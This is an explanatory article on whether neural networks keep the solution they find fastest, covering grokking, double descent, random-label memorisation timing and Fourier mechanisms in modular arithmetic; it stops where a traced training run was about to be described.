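# Memorisation time versus generalisation time: do neural networks keep the solution they find fastest?

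## Memorising, finding the rule, and the claim that the faster one wins

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. The weights can do this in two ways. They can store the answers one by one, which is called a memorising solution and leaves the network no better than guessing on new examples. They can also compute the answers by a procedure that works on new examples too. This is a rule solution, which some papers call the algorithmic or generalising solution. Both solutions give the same answers on the training examples, so it is a long-standing puzzle in machine learning why training so often ends in a rule when memorising would have been enough. According to one proposed answer, the speed-race account, which solution a network shows depends on which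 one training reaches sooner.

Much of the evidence comes from one small task, division modulo a prime number. Take the prime 5. The only numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and any larger result counts as its remainder after division by 5, so that 3 × 4 = 12 counts as 2. To divide a by b, look for the number that gives a when multiplied by b. For 3 ÷ 4 that number is 2, because 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves remainder 3. Fractions never arise, and every division except division by zero has exactly one answer. Five choices of a and four of b make a table of 20 entries. Suppose a network sees these ten in training:

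| a | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ? | 0 | ? |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | ? | 4 |
| 2 | ? | 1 | 4 | ? |
| 3 | 3 | ? | 1 | ? |
| 4 | ? | 2 | ? | ? |

A memorising solution is in effect a list of ten records, such as 1 ÷ 2 = 3 and 2 ÷ 3 = 4. The list has no record for 3 ÷ 4, so the network can only guess, with a one in five chance of being right. A rule solution replaces each divisor by its inverse (the inverses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 3, 2 and 4) and multiplies. This fills in all 20 entries, including the ten question marks. Both solutions get the ten given entries right, so they differ only in how they answer the question marks.

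The task is harder for a network than for a person because the researchers present each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input marks 0 as special or puts 3 next to 4, as if the digits in the table had been swapped for unrelated shapes. The primes are also larger. For a prime p, the table has p(p − 1) entries, or 9,312 for p = 97, and a common choice is to train on a random half of them.

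### How training works, in brief

Training starts from random weights. The loss measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. At each step, gradient descent works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. It takes one step in experiments that use every training example at each step, and many steps in experiments that use small batches. This matters when comparing papers, since some count in steps and some in epochs.

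Training accuracy is the share of training examples the network gets right. Held-out accuracy, which papers usually call test or validation accuracy, is the same share for examples kept out of training. A network with high training accuracy and poor held-out accuracy has overfitted. Most networks in the modular-arithmetic experiments are small Transformers, the design behind current language models. They take a sequence of symbols (here a, the division sign, b and the equals sign) and predict the next one. The starting weights and the choice of training examples are random, so researchers repeat a run with several seeds, the numbers that fix those choices.

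The remaining factor is weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero during training. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, used it on a toy task where the two kinds of solution are visible in the weights. They trained a network on a fixed set of 1,200 sequences, each made of thirty random 1s and 0s, to report whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. While the network was memorising, it had large weights spread over all thirty positions, since memorising requires the 27 irrelevant digits to tell the sequences apart. By the time it answered new sequences correctly, the weights on those 27 digits had shrunk almost to nothing. Held-out accuracy jumped quite sharply, but most of the weights had been moving smoothly from one solution to the other for some time.

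### Networks can fit labels that have no rule

The classical view held that a model with enough freedom to fit anything would fit the noise in its data and then do badly on new examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how much freedom ordinary networks have by training standard image classifiers twice with the same settings, once on the true labels and once on random ones. On CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, a version of the Inception network reached 100% training accuracy both times. It got 85.75% of held-out pictures right after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random labels, which is about what guessing would get. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels, though nobody had tuned the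 settings for that purpose.

A random-label control is a dataset whose labels are random, so there is no rule to find. Any network that fits it has memorised it, which makes it well suited to studying memorisation by itself.

The result also ruled out the easiest explanation of why networks generalise, which is that they are too small to store their training sets and so have to find something more compact. These networks had room to store everything and still did well on true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that the set of functions these networks can represent is not simple, and yet they generalise. Weight decay does not restore the old explanation, because the 85.75% above comes from a run without it, and the figure with it was 86.03%. Something else must therefore determine which of the two solutions a network reaches, and the course of training is an obvious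 candidate.

Zhang and colleagues also reported, though it drew less attention, that random labels took only a small constant factor longer to fit than true ones. This is not quite the comparison needed to test the speed-race account, because a network can fit the true labels without becoming accurate on new pictures. It does show that memorising is fast enough to make the account worth considering.

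### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI and Google reported networks that memorised first and found the rule much later. They trained small Transformers, with two layers and about 400,000 weights outside the symbol tables, to fill in the blanks of operation tables like the one above. Their best-known run used division modulo 97 and trained on half the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. They called the effect grokking, after a word from a Robert Heinlein novel that means understanding something completely.

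The late improvement in that run took place between 100,000 and a million steps, which is nine-tenths of the training, but it looks sudden on the graph because time is on a logarithmic scale. Power and colleagues made the run deliberately extreme to emphasise how late the improvement can begin. They switched off weight decay and extended the budget to a million steps, whereas most of the paper's experiments used strong weight decay and 100,000 steps.

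The generalisation delay is the interval between high training accuracy and high held-out accuracy, and it counts as zero when held-out accuracy becomes high first. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports delays from 100 steps to more than 100,000 on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, with one seed per setting. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on their task of 1s and 0s and found that the delay appeared or disappeared depending on model size, amount of data and weight decay. With enough weight decay the network learned the rule without memorising first, but too much prevented it from learning anything.

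Another experiment in the 2022 paper, which varied the amount of training data, is the most suggestive for the idea of a race. The task was again to fill in the blanks in a table, whose entries were combinations of two rearrangements of five objects. When the training set was between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of the table raised the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%. The time to 99% training accuracy drifted down as the data shrank, and stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves ran close together. Fewer examples mean less to store and less evidence for the rule, so it makes sense that the two times separate as the data shrinks.

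On some tables, the networks never generalised within the training budget. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they fitted the training data but did not generalise even when trained on up to 95% of the table. They would have done the same with random data, although this table follows a rule.

### Double descent, and a theory meant to cover both

A second puzzle from the same years looks similar. As a network grows, its error on held-out data first falls, then rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can first fit its training set exactly, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one of their experiments, with 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a model built from random features, the error peaked at 10,000 features, and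 models far beyond that size had lower error than the best of the small ones. Their explanation is that a model with barely enough freedom can fit every training point only with a contorted function, whereas a larger model has many exact fits available, some of them smooth.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape over training time. When a network of fixed size was large enough, its held-out error fell, rose around the time the network began to fit its training set, and then fell again. The effect was strongest when the researchers had corrupted some of the labels. They connected the versions over training time and network size through a quantity they called effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training and a bigger network both raise it, so they can have similar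 effects.

Power and colleagues doubted that grokking was the same phenomenon. In their runs, the loss on held-out data also rose and then fell a second time, but the second fall came long after the network had fitted its training set, in some cases tens of thousands of epochs later. They also saw no dip in accuracy.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argued that it was the same after all, and in doing so gave the race its first general statement. Davies and colleagues had presented an earlier version at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. They treat a network in training as a collection of patterns, meaning separate mechanisms for getting examples right, which differ in how fast they develop and in how well they generalise. Three kinds matter:

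| Pattern | When it develops | On new examples | In modular division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | early | does well | zero divided by anything is zero |
| Overfitting | soon after the heuristics | does badly | stored answers |
| Slow-generalising | late | does well | the division rule |

On this view, double descent happens when the heuristics are good. They lower the error, the overfitting patterns raise it, and the slow patterns lower it again. Grokking happens when the heuristics are nearly worthless and the slow pattern is perfect, so held-out accuracy gains almost nothing early on that it could later lose, and all the improvement comes at the end.

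Davies and colleagues observed the heuristic in the last column of the table in grokking runs. Early in training on division modulo 97, the network gets every held-out case of 0 ÷ b right and is at chance on the rest, which produces a brief peak of 96 correct answers. Accuracy on the other cases then drops *below* chance, though the dip is too small to notice on the usual graphs. The small table above suggests why this happens. The column for b = 2 contains each of the five numbers exactly once, and the training half includes 3, 1 and 2, so the two missing answers must be 0 and 4. A network that has stored the training entries and favours answers it has seen with that divisor will be wrong more often than one that picks at random.

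The theory also has a mathematical form. At time t, pattern i gets a given training example right with probability

$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i (t - b_i)}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve. Here γ is the highest share of examples the pattern will ever get right, b is the time at which it is halfway there, and α sets how steeply it rises. (The paper calls α the learning speed, but which pattern arrives first depends at least as much on b.) The network gets a training example right if any of its patterns does:

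$$\text{acc}_{\text{train}}(t) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - p_i(t)\bigr)$$

To calculate held-out accuracy, the model also gives each pattern a number g between 0 and 1 for how well it generalises. When several patterns get a training example right, the model averages their values of g, unless one of them is "preferred", in which case it uses only that pattern's g.

That last clause is needed to explain why held-out accuracy reaches 100%. Suppose there are just two patterns, a memorising one with g = 0 and a rule with g = 1, and both have developed fully. Both now succeed on every training example. Without a preference, the model averages 0 and 1, and held-out accuracy stays at 50%. It rises to 100%, as it does in real grokking, only if the rule is the preferred pattern. The speeds determine when each curve rises, but the final held-out accuracy depends on a separate assumption about which pattern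 training favours. The paper's verbal statement of the theory includes both parts, that the slow patterns arrive later and that the training regime ultimately favours them.

Davies and colleagues predicted from this that if model size can stand in for training time, as in double descent, grokking should also appear as networks get bigger. They trained Transformers of many widths on division modulo 97, for 400,000 steps each, with very weak weight decay. As width increased, loss on held-out data fell a little, rose steeply around the width at which networks began to fit the training set, and eventually came down. Only networks well past that width reached high held-out accuracy. This was the first demonstration of what they called model-wise grokking.

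The prediction came true, but it is weak support for a theory of learning speeds, because the result can be explained without a trade-off between fast and slow patterns. Larger networks commonly need fewer steps to reach a given level of performance. If that holds here, the wide networks would have found the rule by step 400,000 while the narrower ones were still learning it, which would produce the same graph.

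Learning speeds may well explain the part of the theory that concerns double descent over training time, but double descent over model size can happen without them. Belkin and colleagues got their curve from random-feature models by computing the exact best fit to the data, choosing the one with the smallest coefficients where several fitted equally well. That calculation involves no training time, so differences in learning speed can't explain the result. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that plain linear models also show double descent, and that it was in the literature three decades before it got its name. It is also less common in practice than its fame suggests. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size.

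### Three things "race" can mean

Describing memorisation and generalisation as a race combines several claims, and one could be true of a network while another is false. Two definitions help separate them. Memorisation time, T_mem, is the training time a network needs to fit a dataset that can only be memorised, usually one with random labels. Generalisation time, T_gen, is the training time it needs to reach high accuracy on examples not used in training.

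The claim about order is that the network reaches the solution with the shorter time first. If T_mem is shorter, the network should memorise first and generalise after a delay, if it generalises at all. If T_gen is shorter, there should be no delay. A network that memorised first despite having a longer T_mem would count against the claim. This is the weakest interpretation of "the faster one wins", and the only one that measuring the two times alone could settle.

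The claim that a network keeps the first solution it finds is false as a general law, because in grokking the network memorises first and later replaces that solution with one that generalises. Pearce and colleagues also found settings under which a network began to generalise, switched to memorising, and then switched back. The claim can still hold for a particular run, since training always ends at some point and may end before the network changes solution. Anyone who had stopped the famous division run at 10,000 steps would have seen only memorisation, with no reason to suspect that the network would later generalise. With enough training, other factors, especially weight decay, can determine which solution remains.

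The claim about suppression is that finding one solution slows down the other. Gradient descent could plausibly cause this, because it changes weights to lower the loss. Once a network has memorised its training set, there is little loss left to lower, so the push towards a rule should weaken. The mathematical model of Davies and colleagues doesn't include suppression, because each pattern in it develops on its own schedule, independently of the others. But when discussing weight decay, they speculate that it speeds up learning the rule by hindering memorisation, which makes sense only if memorisation was slowing down the learning of the rule.

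In an experiment in the appendix of the original grokking paper, Power and colleagues replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with wrong ones, which the network could fit only by storing them as exceptions. Every network reached 100% training accuracy in about the usual time. Up to 1,000 exceptions made little difference to how well the networks generalised, but larger numbers clearly harmed generalisation. So a network can hold a rule and many stored answers at once, which fits poorly with the claim that only the faster solution survives. If one solution suppresses the other, it must do so only partially.

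Suppression also matters for measuring T_gen, which comes from a network that can memorise while it learns the rule. If memorising delays the rule, T_gen already includes some of that delay, and a network that couldn't memorise might learn the rule sooner.

### Does "learned faster" explain anything?

The whole approach seems circular. When a network memorises first, the theory's explanation is that memorising patterns are faster to learn, but the only evidence that they are faster is that the network learned them first. The theory doesn't explain why some patterns should be faster to learn than others, and it provides no way to predict whether memorising or the rule will be faster to learn on a new task.

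The same complaint applies to the mathematical version. Each pattern has four adjustable numbers, so three patterns have twelve, plus a choice of which pattern to prefer. Davies and colleagues picked values that gave the known curves, which was to be expected with that much freedom.

The best defence of the paper is that it offers a framework in which grokking and double descent are one kind of event, and doesn't claim to explain everything about either. That is fair, and grouping things correctly can help researchers find explanations, as classing whales with the mammals did. But the main criticism still holds, because a framework that only groups past observations can't predict what the next network will do.

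Two conjectures might explain what sets the speeds. Pearce and colleagues mention the theory that there are many more ways to memorise a training set than to generalise from it, so a search from random weights will probably find a way to memorise first. The other conjecture is that memorising always takes a middling amount of time, because every answer is about as hard to store as any other, while rules range from trivial (zero divided by anything) to very obscure. That would put memorising between the heuristics and the hard rules, where Davies and colleagues placed it. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither yields a number, so they can be fitted to whatever a network does.

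To avoid circularity, the speeds must be established independently of the outcome they are supposed to explain. One way is to change them deliberately. Davies and colleagues cite 2020 work by Reinhard Heckel and Fatih Furkan Yilmaz, who traced double descent over training time to different layers of a network learning at different rates. When they adjusted the step sizes so that the layers learned at the same pace, the double descent disappeared. This is a proper test because the experimenters set the speeds themselves, and the double descent could have persisted.

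The corresponding step for memorising and finding the rule is to measure the two times separately before checking which solution comes first. The random-label control provides T_mem for a network that has not been trained on the real task. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, did this for modular division. They paired each half-table with a random-label dataset of the same size and asked whether the point where the two times cross predicts where grokking begins. A claim of this form is falsifiable, unlike the bare statement that networks learn fast patterns first.

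## Measuring how long memorising takes

Song and Ye matched each random-label dataset to its division table by the number of bits needed to store the labels. Picking one label out of V equally likely ones takes log₂ V bits, so storing n random labels takes

$$K = n \log_2 V$$

bits, which they call the dataset complexity. Take division modulo 113. The table has 113 × 112 = 12,656 entries, and half of them make a training set of n = 6,328. The network's vocabulary has 115 symbols, the 113 numbers plus the division and equals signs, so each label costs log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits and the whole set about 43,300. (A sign is never the answer to a division, but leaving the two signs out would lower K by less than half a percent.) This is the cost for a network that knows no rule. One that can divide needs to store far less.

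Song and Ye next built a random dataset with the same K. It uses the same vocabulary, so it also has 6,328 examples. Each example is a string of four symbols and a label, all five drawn at random from the 115 symbols. They trained a network on these examples with the settings they used for division, and recorded the first epoch in which training accuracy reached 99%. The average over ten seeds is T_mem for that network and that prime.

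Song and Ye trained two-layer Transformers and varied their size by changing the width, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each symbol. Training used batches of 512 examples, so one epoch on this dataset took 13 steps. It also used strong weight decay and dropout, which switched off a random 20% of the network's internal values at each step. Each run stopped after 5,000 epochs if it had not reached the threshold. There were 4,400 runs, one for each combination of 44 widths, ten primes between 97 and 139, and ten seeds.

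### How much a network can store

The same 43,300 bits may nearly fill a small network and barely register in a large one, so comparing networks requires an estimate of how much each can hold. Song and Ye took their method from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*. It credits a network with the number of bits by which its predictions beat guessing. For labels, the total is

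$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\log_2 V + \log_2 p_i\bigr)$$

where p_i is the probability the network gives to the right label of example i. With 115 symbols, complete confidence in the right label earns 6.85 bits, a probability of one half earns 5.85, and an even spread over all symbols earns nothing. A network that is confidently wrong loses bits.

Morris and colleagues trained language models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity. This was between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the memory for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra memory added no capacity. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the parameter values that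 store the most.

Song and Ye repeated the procedure on a small scale, with six widths from 10 to 22, eight dataset sizes from 1,000 to 9,300 examples, and two seeds. The maximum amount of information a network stored grew almost linearly with its parameter count, by about 0.785 bits per parameter.

This is less than a quarter of what Morris and colleagues found. Strong weight decay, dropout and much shorter training probably account for most of the gap. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, show how much the training procedure matters. They searched for the best settings at each dataset size, trained for up to 40,000 epochs, and required the network to get every random fact right. On their larger datasets, the smallest successful networks held 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. They cite Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, whose language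 models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times but 1 bit after 100 times. Capacity measured this way is the amount of information a particular training procedure stores in a network, which can be well below the most the network could hold.

### Time as a function of how full the network is

The capacity fraction compares the two quantities:

$$f = \frac{K}{C P}$$

Here P is the number of parameters and C is 0.785 bits per parameter. When Song and Ye plotted T_mem against f, the points for all ten primes fell roughly on one curve, which they fitted as

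$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.11 f}$$

for values of f between 0.018 and 0.513. A nearly empty network needs about 12 epochs, and the time doubles with every further 0.062 of capacity that the dataset takes up.

For the prime 113, a network of width 64 has 146,112 parameters and an estimated capacity of about 114,700 bits. The dataset takes up 43,300 of them, so f is 0.378 and the curve gives about 800 epochs. Song and Ye also ran a few separate tests at this prime, with two new seeds per width and, for the narrowest networks, a budget of 30,000 epochs:

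| Width | Parameters | f | Epochs from the curve | Epochs measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 1,543,752 | 0.036 | 18 | 17 (average) |
| 64 | 146,112 | 0.378 | 800 | 814 (average) |
| 56 | 113,512 | 0.486 | 2,700 | 10,416 and 11,724 |
| 52 | 98,748 | 0.559 | 6,000 (extrapolated) | over 30,000 in both runs |
| 50 | 91,750 | 0.602 | 9,600 (extrapolated) | over 30,000 in both runs |

The curve does very well in the first two rows. The wider network in those rows has about eleven times as many parameters as the narrower one but needs 48 times fewer epochs, so it memorises with less total computation even though each epoch takes more.

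The curve fails for the narrower networks. At width 56 the true time is about four times the predicted one, and at widths 52 and 50 the networks did not finish, although by the capacity estimate at least 40% of their storage was free. One reason is that the main experiment stopped at 5,000 epochs, so the fit excluded any slower run. Song and Ye fitted a second exponential, 2.94 e^(15.5 f), to the data from f = 0.22 upwards. This curve is steeper, but at width 56 it still gives only about 5,500 epochs. Basareh and colleagues also found that the training needed rose steeply as they narrowed a network towards the smallest width that could memorise its dataset.

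A network can fail to memorise a dataset that takes up only 56% of its capacity because capacity and T_mem are measured by different standards. The capacity estimate counts partial knowledge, such as a probability of one half on the right label, and Song and Ye measured capacity with dropout off. T_mem requires 99% of the answers to be right with dropout on. Memorising can therefore become impractical well before f reaches 1.

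The fitted times don't depend on the exact value of C, because substituting the definition of f into the fitted curve gives 12.07 e^(14.15 K/P), in which C no longer appears. Song and Ye measured C on networks with at most about 21,000 parameters and applied it to networks a hundred times larger, but an error in C would not change these times. Their main claim is that memorisation time depends only on K/P, the number of bits to store per parameter. The evidence for this comes mainly from varying the size of the network. Across the fitted data f varies 28-fold, but K varies only about 2.2-fold between the smallest prime and the largest, so the effect of dataset size was tested over a much narrower range.

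The curve also applies to only one set of training settings. At width 216, cutting the learning rate (the size of each training step) to a tenth raised the memorisation time from 17 epochs to about 120, as one would expect. At width 64, the same cut raised it from 814 epochs to 1,507, but reducing the rate to three-tenths of its original value lowered the time to 558. A different learning rate would therefore change the curve's shape as well as its height.

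### Why larger networks memorise faster

Researchers had noticed the effect of size well before this. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained simple networks on pictures of handwritten digits after replacing some of the pictures with noise, and counted the epochs until the network fitted every example. The network needed fewer epochs when it had more hidden units and more epochs when it had more examples to fit, and both effects were stronger the more noise the dataset contained. They reasoned that real pictures share patterns, so an extra one adds little to what the network must learn, while each noise picture must be stored separately. Basareh and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kushal Tirumala and others, which found that larger language models also memorised their training text faster, and memorised more of it before they began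 to overfit.

The capacity fraction summarises these findings in one number but does not explain them. Song and Ye propose that the cause is interference. The stored answers share the same weights, so a training step that corrects one can damage others, and the damage is worse when there are many answers and few weights.

They turn this into a calculation. Picture a training step as an arrow in a space with P dimensions, one for each parameter. Suppose that each stored example rules out movement in c of the P dimensions, because moving that way would spoil its answer, and that these directions are random. Removing them leaves, on average, a share 1 − c/P of the arrow's squared length. Doing this for n stored examples in turn leaves

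$$\left(1 - \frac{c}{P}\right)^n \approx e^{-nc/P}$$

If progress slows in proportion to what is left, memorising takes a time proportional to e^(nc/P). Since K = n log₂ V, the exponent is proportional to K/P, as in the fitted curve.

Song and Ye set c to V − 1, one direction for each wrong symbol whose score must stay below the right one's. For the prime 113, c is 114. At width 64 the exponent is then 6,328 × 114 / 146,112 ≈ 4.94, so about 0.7% of each step survives and memorising is about 140 times slower than it would be without interference. At width 216 the exponent is 0.47 and 63% survives. The narrower network should therefore take 87 times as long to memorise as the wider one. The measured ratio was 48, which is fairly close for such a rough calculation.

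It rests on assumptions that Song and Ye have not tested in a Transformer:

- The ruled-out directions are random and independent of each other. Even in the simplest classifiers they are not.
- Removing the directions one example at a time is a fair picture of training. In fact each removal can put back some movement that an earlier one took out, so the final step still damages some answers, and the network has to repair them again and again.
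- The last few unlearned examples determine the total time, which is the inverse of the average rate of progress on them.

The choice of c is another assumption, and Song and Ye compared its consequences with the data only after seeing the fitted curve.

Experiments with batch size provide a partial test. Small batches make training steps noisy, because each step reflects only a few examples. According to one rival theory, the noise helps. It acts like heat, shaking the network over barriers that separate it from a memorising solution. Larger batches should then make T_mem rise more steeply with f. Song and Ye found the opposite. The number multiplying f in the exponent fell from 17.6 with batches of 512 to 7.2 when every step used the whole dataset. (The first figure differs from the 11.11 above because this analysis covers a different range of f and estimates times for unfinished runs.)

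Those two figures depend heavily on the statistical model because many runs never finished, but the raw counts show the same trend. Of the 45 runs in each group, 5 finished with batches of 128, 18 with batches of 512, 23 with batches of 2,048 and 31 with the full dataset, even though the small-batch runs took many more steps per epoch. Basareh and colleagues independently found that random batches caused sudden jumps in the loss that took many steps to repair. When they used every fact at every step, the jumps stopped and smaller networks could memorise the same facts.

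These results fit the general idea of interference, since noisy steps would do more damage to stored answers, but they support the calculation less well. The formula contains no batch noise, so it should be compared with training on the full dataset, where the measured exponent is 7.2. For the ten primes, the formula gives exponents between 11.6 and 15.4. That range is close to the fits to the noisy runs (11.1 and 15.5), but this looks like a coincidence. Song and Ye do add a term for batch noise, but they fitted its size to the data.

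Another rival explanation compares training to a blind search, in which each try would have about a 1 in Vⁿ chance of finding weights that fit n random labels. For the prime 113, the natural logarithm of the search time would be about 30,000. The measured slowdown at width 64, relative to a nearly empty network, has a logarithm of about 4. So gradient descent does not memorise a dataset by chance, however many ways there are to do it. Subtler theories about barriers could still be true. Memorising may also become impossible at some value of f below 1, with the time growing without limit as a network approaches that value. That theory would predict the unfinished runs at widths 52 and 50, but 30,000 epochs are too few to tell whether those networks would memorise the data very slowly or never.

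A result from image classification is also hard to explain by interference alone. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained a network on between 3,125 and 50,000 pictures with random labels. The number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy fell as the number of pictures n grew, following a curve of the form a + b/n from about 59 epochs for the smallest set to about 36 for the largest. It should have risen if the only effect of extra examples were to interfere. The number of epochs also fell with n when they replaced the pictures with random pixels, at least with a fixed batch size, so the decrease did not come from features that natural pictures share.

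The network had several million parameters for at most 166,000 bits of labels, so interference would have been slight enough that a weaker effect in the opposite direction could show. Attri and Guth don't know what that effect is. They also made only one run per setting, and Arpit and colleagues had found that larger datasets of noise images took longer to memorise. Still, the result suggests that bits per parameter may not determine memorisation time outside the networks Song and Ye used.

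### How well random labels stand in for the real task

T_mem is meant to measure how long a network would take to memorise the division table. Song and Ye's random dataset has the same number of bits as the table, but its inputs are structured differently. In the division task every input has the form "a ÷ b =", so the second and fourth symbols never change, and each number appears in dozens of training examples. In the random dataset all four symbols vary, and two examples rarely have more than one symbol in common. The random examples are therefore probably easier to tell apart, and if so, the measured T_mem would be too short for the division table. Song and Ye acknowledge that equal bits do not guarantee equal difficulty.

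*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) describes a closer match, an experiment that kept the inputs of modular addition, all 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, and replaced only the answers. Because a + b equals b + a, each pair got the same random label in either order, which left 6,441 labels to store. Larger networks memorised more of them. But the experiment measured how much networks memorised, not how long they took, so it does not show how far off Song and Ye's times are.

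The scoring method makes a bigger difference. Song and Ye scored training answers during each epoch, with dropout on. When they scored the same networks after each epoch with dropout off, T_mem fell by a factor of 2 to 14. The 800 epochs at width 64 would become between about 60 and 400. The reduction was largest for narrow networks, so the scoring method affects how steeply T_mem depends on size. It also affects the comparison with T_gen, because they scored held-out accuracy with dropout off.

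Dropout also affects the two kinds of learning differently. Arpit and colleagues compared several techniques for preventing overfitting and found that dropout was best at limiting memorisation of random labels without hurting accuracy on real pictures. A random-label control with dropout may therefore overstate how slow memorising is relative to learning the rule. Song and Ye kept dropout at 20% in all their experiments, so their data can't show how large this effect is.

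Song and Ye left out of the averages 1,076 censored runs, about a quarter of the total, which ended before reaching the threshold. Almost all came from 105 combinations of width and prime in which none of the ten seeds reached the threshold, so these combinations have no T_mem and do not appear in the fit. Only 26 runs are missing from the other 335 combinations, so most of the averages are sound. The main problem is at the edge of the curve, where the slowest networks are missing.

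Networks trained on random labels do more than store answers. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained an image classifier on 20,000 randomly labelled pictures and then on 25,000 different ones. The second round was faster than training from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which can itself speed up later learning, so they scaled the weights back to their original size between the rounds, and the second round was still faster.

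They traced part of it to the first layer, whose weights had aligned with the main directions in which the pictures vary. With a different starting scale and number of label classes, the first round slowed the second, because the later layers had become too specialised. The time needed to fit random labels thus includes some learning about the inputs that a network would also have to do on the real task. Song and Ye's random strings have no such directions of variation, but their networks still had to learn a usable representation of each of the 115 symbols.

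Networks learn something about the inputs in this way, but they do not learn a rule. Attri and Guth trained twenty networks from different starting weights on the same randomly labelled pictures. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures. On new pictures, each network grew more confident as training went on, but the networks increasingly disagreed with each other, and a new picture was equally likely to be given any of the ten labels. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new pictures as well.

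## Measuring how long finding the rule takes

To measure T_gen, Song and Ye trained networks on the real task. Each network saw half of a division table, and after every epoch they tested it on the other half with dropout off. T_gen is the first epoch in which the network got at least 99% of those held-out entries right, averaged over ten seeds. They again left out runs that never reached the threshold, which were only 212 of the 3,270 runs in the data behind their fitted law.

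T_gen is a less pure measure than T_mem because the network can store answers while it learns the rule. Song and Ye acknowledge this problem and leave it for later work.

### What the network has to build

Modular addition is the easiest case to picture because it works like a clock. For the prime 5, the numbers 0 to 4 are placed around a circle, a fifth of a turn apart. Adding 3 and 4 means starting from 0 and turning by three fifths, then by four fifths, which ends at 2. A network starts with arbitrary values for each symbol, so it has to learn both to place the symbols around a circle and to combine the turns.

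Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in the weights of a one-layer Transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The network represents each number a by cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/p and the frequency k is the number of times the sequence of numbers winds around the circle. It combines the values for a and b using the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sine. Each possible answer c then gets the score

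$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k s_k \cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

where s_k is the strength of frequency k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A single frequency would be a poor guide, because the two runners-up would get 0.998. But each frequency has different runners-up, so when the network adds several together, the right answer stands out.

This network used five frequencies, which accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Nanda and colleagues found that it did no better than chance without those five, and that its loss fell by 70% when they removed all the others.

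Division needs a different circle. Doubling repeatedly modulo 5, starting from 1, gives 1, 2, 4, 3 and then 1 again. Placing the numbers around a circle in that order, at positions 0 to 3, turns division into subtraction of positions. In 3 ÷ 4, the positions are 3 and 2, the difference is 1, and the number at position 1 is 2, the correct answer. Mathematicians call the waves around this circle multiplicative characters, and for the prime 113 they come in 56 frequencies. Zero is not on the circle, so the network has to handle it separately.

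Song and Ye tested whether their networks depended on these waves by editing only the last weight matrix in ten trained networks. This matrix turns internal values into a score for each symbol, and between four and nine frequencies dominated it. Removing those frequencies lowered median accuracy from 99.53% to 53.36%, while keeping only them gave 93.97%. Removing the same number of other frequencies at random lowered accuracy by only about 0.01 percentage points, though those were weaker to begin with. Memorisation may account for some of the remaining 53%, because accuracy was measured on the whole table, including the half used for training.

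### The rule takes shape before accuracy rises

Held-out accuracy stays low for most of a grokking run, so it can't show when a network starts to build the rule. Nanda and colleagues instead removed the five final frequencies from the network's scores at many points in the run and recalculated the loss on the training examples. The more the network relies on the rule for its training answers, the more this loss should rise.

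Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training data without using those frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing them did more and more damage, although the ordinary training and held-out losses barely moved. The network was gradually switching from stored answers to the rule. Held-out loss dropped suddenly only after that, as the stored answers faded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, still describes grokking this way. In a run like this, T_gen includes both the time to build the rule and the time for stored answers to stop interfering with it.

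Song and Ye traced one of their own runs, on division modulo 113 at width 128. Every five epochs they recorded how much of the pattern in the weights belonged to each frequency:

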